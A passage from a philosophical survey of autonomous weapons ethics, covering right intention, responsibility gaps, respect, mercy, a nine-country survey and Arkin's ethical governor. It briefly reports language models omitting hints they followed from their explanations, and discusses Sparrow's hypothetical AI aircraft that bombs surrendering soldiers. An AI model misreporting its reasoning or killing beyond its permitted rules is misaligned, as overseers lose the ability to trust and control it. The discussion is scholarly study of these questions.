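2. To act for a reason, one needs beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of treating some fact as a reason.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
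4. So a machine that decides whom to kill does not act for the right reasons, which counts against using it.

To support the first premise, they imagine two soldiers, each serving a country that is justly defending itself against invasion. One is a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He likes following orders and kills many enemy soldiers, always obeying the rules on distinction and proportionality. The other soldier hates the ethnic group to which most of the invaders belong, and enlists because the war lets him kill them. He also obeys the rules.

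Purves and colleagues expect both men to trouble us, although neither has killed anyone he was forbidden to kill. They think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, since it kills on instruction and harm doesn't make it hesitate. An army can't screen out every sociopath who applies, but deliberately recruiting large numbers of them would be different, and Purves and colleagues compare buying autonomous weapons to doing that.

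### Right intention

Purves and colleagues connect this with right intention, the last of Aquinas's three conditions for a just war. The condition traditionally applies to the decision to fight. A government that invades a neighbour where a massacre is under way has a just cause, but it lacks right intention if its motive is to take the neighbour's oil. Purves and colleagues extend the condition to each soldier's acts in battle. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, find the same concern in Christian writers who cared about the state of a soldier's will while he killed, and later in Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972).

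In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) argues that the requirement of right intention does not extend to autonomous weapons. It applies to the politicians and military leaders who take a country to war, and no autonomous weapon does that. Within a chain of command, he argues, it is plausibly enough if commanders give their orders with the right intention. He also sees no problem in the weapons' resemblance to a sociopath, because armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense to interfere.

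This reflects an older disagreement about what makes killing permissible. Leveringhaus describes one tradition, going back to Aquinas, in which it depends on the killer's intentions. In another, it depends on whether the person killed had made himself liable to attack, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist soldier is a bad man but does nothing impermissible when he shoots an invader, and a machine's lack of reasons wouldn't make its killings impermissible either.

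Purves and colleagues borrow an everyday example to show that motives change the value of an act. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives them only to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully. But even the spiteful giver is allowed to give her flowers, and the dispute about weapons is over what armies are allowed to do. The example supports the claim that killing for the right reasons is better, but not the claim that killing without them is forbidden.

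### Bad reasons and no reasons

Burri thinks the comparison with the sociopath fails. The sociopath behaves well only because a decent superior controls him, so he is plainly defective, whereas the argument assumes a perfect machine. Some of our unease about him is probably about what he would do under a worse officer. The racist soldier is a more convincing example of someone who does the right thing in a way that is still wrong, but we are disturbed by his hatred, which a machine doesn't have.

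Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the original argument, concede that it "cuts both ways". A weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the weapon. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further. He thinks deploying weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to deploying regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. Reasons alone would favour human troops only if the troops were ideal. Even then, he argues, the lives that autonomous weapons might save could make the weapons preferable.

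Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason compared with killing for no reason. Suppose 90 out of 100 soldiers kill for the right reasons and ten kill out of hatred. Replacing them all with machines removes the 90 along with the ten. Someone who thinks acting for the right reasons has great value could reasonably prefer to keep the soldiers.

Arandjelović would call 90 far too high. He argues that professional soldiers seldom kill for a right reason, because they have let institutions with a poor moral record choose whether they fight, and few of them understand why their wars are supposed to be just. This is a fair point about the reasons for a war, but it applies less to reasons within one, since a soldier with only a vague idea of why his country is fighting may still hold his fire because he sees a child.

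Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, argues that the in-principle argument is unsound, meaning that a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise is the most open to challenge. If right intention binds only leaders, or if permission to kill depends on the target's liability, the person who fires doesn't need to have the right reasons. Simpson takes the argument to conclude that using the weapons is impermissible. A weaker conclusion, that the missing reasons are one consideration against using them, is harder to refute. Burri herself grants something close to this, since she thinks that when the risk to one's own soldier is very small, the morally best way to kill an unjust enemy is for a soldier to do it with empathy and for the right reasons.

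### Whether a machine could have a reason

Skerker and colleagues hold that acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that these probably require consciousness. The claim that machines have no such states seemed safer before machines could hold a conversation. Arandjelović answers that a reason is only a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and that the weights of an artificial network can hold it as well as connections between neurons can. His definition is too broad, because on a loose reading of "knowledge", a landmine's pressure plate would have a reason for setting off the charge when it registers a footstep.

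A stricter test is whether a system's decisions change when the reasons do. One could describe the captain's case to a language model, then describe it again with one fact changed. The advice should shift towards bombing if the family has moved out, but stay the same if only the family's surname is different. A model that passed many such tests would respond to moral reasons, at least in its behaviour. Responding to moral reasons also includes responding to criticism. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to interpret blame and react to it appropriately, because it is certain to make mistakes.

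A model's explanation of its own reasons is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. When researchers put hints in test questions, models often followed the hints but left them out of their explanations. People also invent reasons after the fact, but an officer who reads a model's justification for a strike still can't assume that it describes what produced the recommendation.

Philosophers disagree about whether responding in this way would be enough. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis, argues that moral agents must have mental states about the world, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that because they feel nothing, they do not truly respond to reasons. If she is right, no score on a test of moral reasoning would show that a model had a reason for anything. AI Impacts' *Machines and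 Moral Judgment* describes moral reasoning as holding one's own motivations at a distance and choosing whether to act on them. It argues that general-purpose machines will have to do this to behave well, and that building them will require a better understanding of moral judgements. A language model can already criticise and revise its first answer, but it is much less clear that it has a motivation behind that answer to hold at a distance.

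Greater accuracy therefore doesn't weaken the right-reasons argument. The argument would stop applying only to a machine with beliefs and desires of its own, and there is no agreed way to tell when someone has built one. Purves and colleagues also found the prospect of such a machine unsettling because, if it were an excellent moral agent, people might be obliged to hand over all their moral decisions to it, in peace as well as war.

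### How much the objection weighs

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for the weapon's reasons. *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016) treats autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions their programmers have made, though it still objects to replacing human agency in war. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that the weapons are morally problematic in principle. If the weapon is only an instrument, its lack of reasons matters no more than a rifle's. But someone who fires a rifle usually has a reason for shooting at a particular person. A commander who sends a drone to search a whole district has a reason to destroy launchers, but can't yet have a reason to bomb the particular yard the drone later finds.

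Purves and colleagues claim that there is always a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Their objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose anyone. Yet they accept that the discriminating mine would be a moral improvement in that it would spare civilians. Few people would go back to the ordinary mine to avoid the objection, so the objection can't weigh much against civilian lives.

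Driverless cars raise a similar difficulty, since they sometimes have to decide who gets hurt. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely make such decisions. Dombrovszki asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before the objection applies. Purves and colleagues give no figure, and in the end they are prepared to accept that perhaps no autonomous system, including a car, should make morally serious decisions.

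Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute the argument with an ideal war. Two countries agree to settle their quarrel by sending only machines into a zone with no people in it, and both respect the result. Nobody suffers, so the war must be permissible, yet Madock thinks the argument would still forbid it. It would not, because its first premise concerns matters of life and death, and machines that can only destroy each other don't decide any. The argument does apply when there are people in the zone. Anyone who relies on it then has to say how many more wrongful deaths they would accept to have a human being do the killing for the right reasons.

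## The case from responsibility, respect and mercy

Some philosophers would object to letting a machine kill even if it could judge as well as the best soldier. They fear that nobody would be held responsible for the death, that being killed by a machine insults the victim, or that a machine would never spare someone it could lawfully kill.

### Who would stand trial

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, or wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is an AI.

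The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

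Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage has to answer for a shell that lands in the wrong place, and the same is true of any weapon that is merely unpredictable. But autonomous weapons are attractive because they choose targets themselves. Sparrow argues that the more a choice is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish an officer for it.

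The machine is the remaining candidate for responsibility, but holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it. A court could order someone to lock up or destroy a robot, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way people take seriously. If they later learned it was innocent, they would have to feel that they had gravely wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this test. If one did, its death would matter as much as a soldier's, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

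This counts against the weapons only if someone *must* be responsible for deaths in war, which Sparrow thinks is a condition of fighting justly. A dead man's relatives deserve to know who killed him and why, and courts can't prosecute war crimes without defendants. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin". Sparrow allows for freak accidents but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, among which he counts anti-personnel mines.

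Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander doesn't control, yet he is too young to bear the full blame for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain too independent to be mere tools, but not developed enough to be culpable, for the foreseeable future. The army must then either punish the commander unfairly or punish nobody, which is unfair to the dead.

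The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that existing systems were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) went further and conceded that the argument probably depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some of the weapons then being designed would have no agency at all. Skerker and colleagues add that if a weapon never made a mistake, it is hard to see why it would matter that nobody could be blamed for one.

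### Bridges, drugs and dams

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is almost competent is negligent, like handing a learner driver the car keys and staying at home.

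They accept that a killing by children can sometimes leave nobody fully responsible. Their example is the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But armies arm robots and send them out, which nobody did with those boys, so the responsibility lies with the generals and politicians who decide to do so. The legal doctrine of command responsibility supports this conclusion.

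This is convincing about reckless commanders, but less so about an army that tested a weapon thoroughly and had no reason to expect it to kill the wrong people. Simpson and Müller approach that case through an analogy with engineering. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in once-in-300-years rain, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to prevent this would have done more good elsewhere. They call the reliability a product ought to have its "tolerance level".

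A person or company can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Suppose a safety standard allows a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, and the drug meets it. If a patient does hallucinate, the company is responsible and may owe him compensation, but it isn't to blame, because it did everything it ought to have done.

Governments would set a standard for robot weapons, engineers would have to build to it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions it assumed. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the standard tolerated an attack on one civilian for every 100 combatants, for example, some civilians would die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this, and think the main question is whether it is fair to expose those civilians to the risk.

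Using robots to shift risk from soldiers to civilians looks unfair at first. Unlike people who cross a bridge, who choose to use it and benefit from it, civilians in a war zone haven't agreed to face robots, and the attacker's soldiers gain by staying out of danger. To find out when such a shift is acceptable, Simpson and Müller start from two policies that the philosopher James Lenman compared, E and F, and add their own, G. In each case, 20 million people begin with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

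| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it puts a million people in five times the danger they started with for everyone else's benefit. That is a good reason to reject it. G also distributes risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that robot weapons can be like G. The attacker's soldiers face no risk, and the enemy's civilians face some, but less than they would from a human army. Under the slogan "Regulate; don't ban," they therefore set two conditions. Robots must endanger civilians less than human troops would, and the remaining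 risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller also compare the robots to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but if it drowns fewer villagers than the floods did, the villagers are better off. But nobody causes the floods, whereas an invading army creates the danger that its robots reduce. Sparrow makes a similar point about civilians who say they would rather face robots than soldiers. The invader has in effect made them choose between two threats to their lives, so their consent is close to coerced. Simpson and Müller's reasoning works much better for a country that is entitled to fight and would otherwise send soldiers than for an aggressor.

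The argument also assumes that the number of wars stays the same. Suppose robots halve the danger to civilians in each war, but governments fight three times as often because their own soldiers stay at home. Civilians then face 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the original danger. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and don't claim to have answered it.

Even so, they have closed most of the responsibility gap, because somebody armed the machine and somebody approved the standard it had to meet. They still can't provide the explanation that Sparrow thinks relatives deserve. An official can tell a widow that the weapon met its standard, but not why it attacked her husband rather than another man. But the widow of a man killed by a stray shell gets no better answer, and few people conclude that artillery is wrong in itself.

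### What an attacker owes his target

Sparrow's remark about vermin suggests an objection that would remain even if a court could always find someone to punish. He develops it from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that whatever one person deliberately does to another, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that the other person could recognise that it was directed at him. On this view, a soldier may shoot an enemy because the enemy is fighting, but may not kill the enemy's children to break his spirit. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, no such relationship exists between attacker and target, because in a sense nobody has decided that this man should die.

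He concedes that the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and she may stand in the right relationship to her victims after all. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom it will kill, and someone who lays a mine can't know. Many people dislike such weapons, but the ethics of war doesn't clearly rule them all out.

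Sparrow concedes that if the robot is only a means, the objection has to rest on convention, a shared understanding of what counts as respectful. He doesn't think this makes the objection trivial. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any of their customs. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to killer robots, and takes it to mean that people regard sending a machine to kill someone as deeply disrespectful. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty against the weapons, but admits that the case is much weaker than the weapons' critics would like.

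Simpson and Müller expect this convention to change, as others have. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines and then got used to them. Artillery kills large numbers of people from far away, and only people nostalgic for chivalry still consider it dishonourable. Simpson and Müller grant that some people might currently prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a robot, but they think the horror will fade as robots become ordinary.

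That may be a good prediction, but an insult today is still an insult even if nobody will mind it in thirty years. It is more awkward for Sparrow that a ban would stop people from getting used to the weapons, and so preserve the attitude that justified it. To say whether that attitude is worth preserving, he needs a reason that isn't itself a convention.

### An agreement between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues offer such a reason. Killing a person normally violates his rights. They argue that a soldier who kills an enemy soldier within the rules doesn't violate them, because soldiers on both sides have given up to each other the right not to be attacked. Nobody signs anything. It is a way of describing what people take on when they enlist, and it lets each side defend its own country. They haven't given the right up to everyone, so a terrorist who kills a soldier still wrongs him. The argument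 against autonomous weapons then runs as follows:

1. A soldier can give up this right only to a moral equal, someone who can have duties and who understands what a human life is worth.
2. An autonomous weapon has no plans of its own and no death to fear, so it can't understand what his life is worth to the man it attacks.
3. An officer who has permission to kill him can't pass it on to something that could never have received it from him.
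4. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them, even if it attacks only combatants and obeys every rule.

The third step of the argument uses the example of an accountant, who may not send a client's financial papers to another firm just because she lets him see them. Rifles and long-range missiles don't raise this problem, because a human still does the targeting.

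If this argument is right, the weapons are disrespectful whatever the public feels about them. But it relies on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other. Many philosophers reject that doctrine. They think a soldier defending his country against an unjust invasion has given up no rights, so the invaders wrong him whatever weapon they use. Skerker and colleagues don't try to persuade these critics. They mainly want to explain why so many people find the weapons repellent, and one of the three admits that he doesn't find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

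The argument also condemns some human killing. Its proponents accept that soldiers can't give up their rights to a sadistic sociopath, so an army with such a man among its snipers already wrongs the people he shoots.

Since the agreement is imaginary, we can also ask what soldiers would agree to. Many might choose to face a machine over a frightened conscript if the machine were better at noticing raised hands. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a soldier can't give a right to a machine, even if he wants to, any more than he could give one to a power lathe. An officer could reply that she is using the machine as a tool and isn't passing her permission to anyone. Skerker and colleagues accept this for unsophisticated weapons, but say that a sophisticated one does the targeting itself and so comes between her and the people it kills. They don't say exactly where one kind ends and the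 other begins, and many real weapons, such as loitering munitions, could be classed as either.

### Letting a man go

The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is asleep or eating breakfast, but doesn't require him to. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer collected cases from soldiers' memoirs in which men had an easy, lawful shot and didn't want to take it.

George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature, and he didn't fire. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found he couldn't shoot. He asked his corporal to do it, and the corporal refused too. Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath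 and disliked the idea of killing a naked man, so he gave the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

Walzer doesn't suggest that these men had a duty to hold their fire. A weapon that followed the laws of war perfectly could kill all three enemies, and nobody could say it had made a mistake. Skerker and colleagues count the ability to refrain from using a right as part of moral maturity, as when a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill.

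An engineer could program a weapon to spare anyone who was bathing or half-dressed. The weapon would be following a rule written in advance, while Orwell had no rule and was surprised by what he saw. The man with the trousers would survive in either case. Anyone who values mercy because it saves lives should therefore ask whether soldiers or machines spare more people. If machines do, the objection holds only if it also matters that somebody looked at the man and chose to let him live.

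A related claim is that killing ought to weigh on somebody's conscience. Skerker and colleagues describe a soldier who needs a quiet moment after taking a life, or who talks about it soberly years later. They call the feeling "agent-regret", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for what people feel about harm they caused without being at fault. A truck driver who blamelessly kills a child will feel it, and we would think less of him if he didn't. A weapon doesn't feel agent-regret, but the officer who launches it can. Skerker and colleagues concede that experienced soldiers may come to kill without much emotion, and they require only the capacity to feel the weight of a killing. The officer has that capacity, although she is less likely to feel that weight about a man she never saw, as is already true of an artillery crew.

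But soldiers can also be cruel. The freedom that let Lussu spare an enemy has let other soldiers murder prisoners. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, writes that the human alternative may be "poorly trained and/or racist heavily-armed 19-year-olds". A soldier who shoots a prisoner commits a crime, whereas the sergeant who shot the bathing German broke no rule. If a machine removed both cruelty and mercy, fewer people would have their rights violated, but some whom a soldier might have spared would die. It's hard to know how much would be lost, because a few memoirs can't show how often soldiers are merciful.

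An army could use software that can block a strike but can't order one. Soldiers would still be free to spare a lawful target, and would find it harder to attack an unlawful one. The argument from mercy is strongest as a case for this arrangement and against letting a machine make the final decision to fire. It is weak where nobody would have seen the target's face anyway.

### What people in nine countries think

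If respect depends partly on convention, public attitudes are evidence of what it requires. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos ran it between 28 January and 2 March 2026, using quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents came from Ipsos's online panels, so the results describe adults who use the internet. They rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

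| Country | AI analyses satellite images | Autonomous system destroys enemy units | Machines should never decide on life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
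| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5, though the scale starts at 1.) Many people seem to have agreed that machines should never make such decisions, yet found a machine that makes them fairly acceptable. The wording may partly explain this. The question described a *defence* system and "enemy units", which could mean tanks or men, and Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would probably have met more moral opposition.

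In the same survey, people who were one standard deviation more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, while those who were one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits to society rated it 0.74 points higher. Opinions of this weapon therefore depended more on attitudes to AI in general than on a moral principle about killing. This is some evidence against Sparrow's reading of public hostility as a judgement about respect. It fits Simpson and Müller's prediction that familiarity will reduce the hostility, though a single survey can't show a trend.

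The averages may somewhat overstate acceptance, because people opposed on principle were more likely to give no answer. In France 28.5 per cent of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Jungherr and colleagues also didn't survey Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where more people have reason to imagine themselves as the target.

Attitudes can help show what an act expresses. If everyone in a country regards spitting on a grave as contempt, someone who knows this and does it anyway shows contempt. But a survey could support Sparrow in this way only if its questions were about whether death by machine is an insult, and the questions in this one were about whether autonomous weapons were appropriate, ethical or morally acceptable. It is also unclear whose attitudes count. If national opinion settled the matter, a British soldier might have a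 complaint against a robot that a Taiwanese soldier lacked, which is hard to believe. Sparrow could say that the convention has to be international, but the lukewarm acceptance in most of these countries doesn't suggest that such a convention exists.

No survey can show that a convention deserves to last, or how many lives it would be right to lose to keep it. Sparrow himself treats respect for an enemy's humanity as a duty that exists regardless of public opinion. Skerker and colleagues, who agree with him that the weapons are disrespectful, warn against treating polls as decisive without examining them critically. Their own argument is that soldiers can't give up their rights to a machine. If that is true, it would still be true if all 9,000 respondents had thought the weapon completely appropriate.

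## The case for delegating to machines that do better

If a machine would wrongly kill fewer people than a soldier would, anyone who still prefers the soldier for the sake of responsibility, respect or mercy has to accept the extra deaths. Defenders of autonomous weapons start from this argument, and few of them claim that the machines would be perfect.

### The average soldier as the standard

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of this case. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he doubts that any autonomous weapon will behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that such weapons can behave better than soldiers. In the essay *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard describes Arkin's standard as "performance above the level of the average human soldier".

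Arkin compares machines with human soldiers. Citing a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, he concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield. Critics sometimes take on a bolder claim than his. *War criminality* (2022), a paper from Article 36, a British group that wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, quotes a summary in which Arkin's machines would be incapable of breaking the laws of war. A single massacre by a machine would refute that claim but not Arkin's, because soldiers commit massacres too.

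Several of his reasons for expecting machines to do better concern their abilities. Machines could have better sensors, combine more information in less time, and feel no fear or anger. They need not distort new information to fit prior expectations, as the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* may have done before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They could also monitor the soldiers beside them and report crimes.

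Another reason to delegate, which doesn't depend on clever software, is that a robot can wait when a soldier might not be able to. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may have to shoot, because he could be killed if he waits. If a robot waits and that turns out to be a mistake, the army loses a robot. But a robot that a soldier steers from a safe distance can wait too, so this argument supports taking the soldier out of danger, but not necessarily letting the machine decide.

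Arkin (2015) would restrict autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as guarding a demilitarised zone or countering snipers, in wars between states where few civilians are present. They would work alongside soldiers, who could override them. He also lists clearing rooms, which seems inconsistent because civilians hide in rooms. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and he has said he would accept a ban if they can't reduce civilian deaths. If they can, he thinks armies may be morally required to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban, once made a similar argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities.

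### How an ethical governor would work

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine within safe speeds. Arkin and two colleagues designed an "ethical governor" to do something similar for a weapon. It is a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons themselves. A person must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The program then works like this:

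1. Before the mission, people encode the constraints. Prohibitions from the laws of war go into a permanent store, which takes two keys to change. The rules of engagement for the mission, including any orders that certain targets must be attacked, go into a temporary one.
2. The sensors classify a possible target and report how certain they are. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set for the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
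3. The program turns the situation into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with every prohibition. One match blocks the attack.
4. If nothing matches, the program checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack. If they don't, the robot holds its fire.
5. The program tries different weapons and release points to find the one that will hit the target with the least destruction. If even that would do too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.
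6. Only an attack that passes every check reaches the weapons. When the program blocks one, it reports which rule was responsible.

The team tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, and allowed the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

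The taxi was an acceptable loss under a table that set five levels of military importance against four levels of collateral damage. The table permitted no collateral damage for the least important targets and even a high level for the most important. The team made up the values for the demonstration, but a real army would have to choose some, and choosing them is the moral judgement that the captain faced above the repair shop. The governor consistently applies a judgement that people have already made, and Arkin says it needn't reproduce the full moral faculties of a human being.

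The simulation also assumed that targets had been identified correctly, which is the hardest technical part. If the sensors identify a wedding procession as a convoy with high confidence, no prohibition will be triggered. Arkin lists better ways of telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" that remain, and he calls his own research baby steps.

The governor also depends on what people load into it. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired unless a human overrode it, because the hospital's coordinates would have been among its constraints. But the American military's investigation found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites. A drone launched without that list would have had to recognise the hospital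 from the air.

Howard concedes that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that another army could build a governor that fires when in doubt. He is working on machines that would learn moral habits from examples, somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that people could then neither predict such a machine nor find out why it fired. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that they mostly invent their justifications afterwards. That may be true of people, but bad judgement in one trained network, unlike in one soldier, is a reason to suspect every copy, because they have all learned the same thing.

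### Law without favour or fatigue

Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, goes much further than Arkin. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), he argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate as much of it as possible, including the law of war. The rule of law is meant to have people live by principles that apply impartially to everyone, but the people who administer it are biased and weak-willed, and they get tired. Engineers could make machines without these failings, so machines would come closer to the ideal.

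Biased people would still design the machines, but MacIntosh answers that they would do so at leisure, with colleagues checking their work and groups with different interests looking for bias, while a soldier decides under fire. A machine would only need to do one job at least as well as the fallible person who does it now. It wouldn't have to master all of morality, since people don't have to either. Police officers, for example, don't write laws, and a private doesn't have a general's responsibilities.

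He imagines a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons for revenge. It might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself, which would fight without joining the cycle of reprisals. This could well save lives, but the weapons would not be impartial, because they would belong to a government that has taken a side and written their rules. They would apply those rules consistently, which is valuable if the rules are fair.

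MacIntosh himself has doubts about his argument, which fits law best if law is a set of clear rules to apply literally. If law is a continuing debate over what ambiguous rules mean, he thinks people could automate the simpler parts, such as parking fines. The law of war contains both fairly clear rules, such as the one against bombing a marked hospital, though even that has exceptions, and ambiguous ones, such as the rule on proportionality. He adds that understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it.

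MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, argues that the moment just before a weapon strikes can be the worst time to decide whether to stop it. Many people want a human to have the last word then, like a state governor who can halt an execution. But a planner may have had better information and a clearer head the day before, and a radio link that lets a commander recall a weapon may also let an enemy hack it. News that far more people will die than expected is a good reason to stop, but in his view a pang of compassion that the planner foresaw is not. Even where a person or machine should reconsider, he writes, "it matters less what makes the call, more that it be the right call".

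But a pang of conscience may be a sign that the plan was wrong. MacIntosh accepts that people sometimes learn something about morality when they are about to act, and he would keep autonomous weapons recallable or teach them to learn in the same way. In other cases he suggests learning afterwards, for instance by interviewing witnesses and relatives, which might help later targets but comes too late for the person killed.

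### Sparing the people who do the killing

In an essay on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen argues against banning autonomous weapons, even if they only do as well as people. He starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and so should use drones where it can. Riesen extends the principle to psychological and moral risk. A drone pilot in Nevada is safe from enemy fire, but he may still suffer trauma or bear the guilt of a wrongful killing. If an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as a piloted drone does on average, using it would spare him both.

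Riesen thinks 100 units of pain for one person are worse than one unit each for 100 people, and that the same is true of blame. He imagines a strike on three terrorists that will also kill three civilians. Either one commander or a panel of 11 people could decide, and both are equally likely to be right. He prefers the panel because its members would share the blame for a mistake. Autonomous weapons would likewise spread blame among designers, testers and regulators.

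Sharing blame for deaths does nothing for the people killed, and it might make those who share it careless, since each has less to answer for. Riesen replies that shared blame could affect how a drone pilot behaves but not how a machine does. However, it can still affect the officer who decides where to send the machine.

His other argument is that robots could also spare enemy lives. Armies ought to use non-lethal means when they can do so without undue risk to their soldiers, and they can expose robots to risks that they couldn't ask a person to take. Riesen mentions John Canning's proposal for a machine that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. It would disarm a frightened householder with a rifle without killing him. Riesen grants that remotely piloted machines could do this as well.

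### When every unit makes the same mistake

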